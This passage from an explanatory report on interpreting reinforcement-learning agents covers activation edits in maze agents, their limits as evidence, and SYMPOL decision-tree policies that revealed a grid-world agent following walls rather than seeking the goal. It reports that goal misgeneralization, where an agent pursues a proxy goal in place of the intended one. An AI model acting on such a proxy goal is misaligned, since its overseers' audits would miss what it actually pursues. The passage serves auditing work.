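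The researchers also set the activations to zero in chosen parts of the maze. The agent then avoided those parts, whichever object was there, even though nothing blocked its way. The later convolutional layers seemed to mark places to visit and to use the same channels for all the keys. An auditor who looked in those layers for a "blue key channel" like the cheese channels could have found none and wrongly concluded that the agent did not favor the blue key.

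An edit that redirects an agent shows that the edited activations can control its behavior, but doesn't show that they normally control it in the same way. Many of the successful single-location edits in the Heist network used activation values beyond the 99.9th percentile of those in ordinary play. The results also come mostly from one network at one training checkpoint, and it was hard to predict which edit would lead the agent to which object.

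Before deployment, editing is most useful when it tests a specific interpretation of an attribution map. Removing the coin feature would have done this for the CoinRun agent.

### Policies that people can read

A team that hasn't yet trained its agent could choose a policy that people can read directly. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, developed SYMPOL, a method that uses reinforcement learning to train a decision tree. At each step, the tree selects an action through a series of yes-or-no tests on the agent's surroundings.

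Marton tested this on a small grid world where the agent must avoid lava and reach a goal square. During training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The agent solved the task every time, but none of the tests in its tree involved the goal. It had learned to avoid stepping into lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall. When Marton moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. After Marton retrained the agent with random positions, its tree included the goal, and the agent solved the new levels.

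The thesis presents this as goal misgeneralization, though an agent that gets stuck is closer to a capability failure. Still, before anyone had changed the scene, the tree revealed a missing goal and a rule about movement, which a heatmap can't easily show.

Readable policies can perform worse than neural networks. SYMPOL matched or beat an ordinary neural network on most of the grid worlds, but in a game about landing a spacecraft it averaged −57 points against the network's 241. Trees also work poorly on raw images, as Marton notes. A visual agent would first need another network to convert the image into a list of objects, and reading the tree would not reveal a shortcut in that network.

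Converting a trained network into a decision tree lets a team keep its existing agent, but the tree may describe a different policy. On a pendulum-balancing task, Marton's neural network scored −191, while the trees trained to copy it scored −1,251 and −854. A tree that loses this much of the agent's skill may also lose its proxy goal, so before interpreting the tree, the team should check that its actions match the agent's, including in scenes where the proxy and intended goals lead to different actions.
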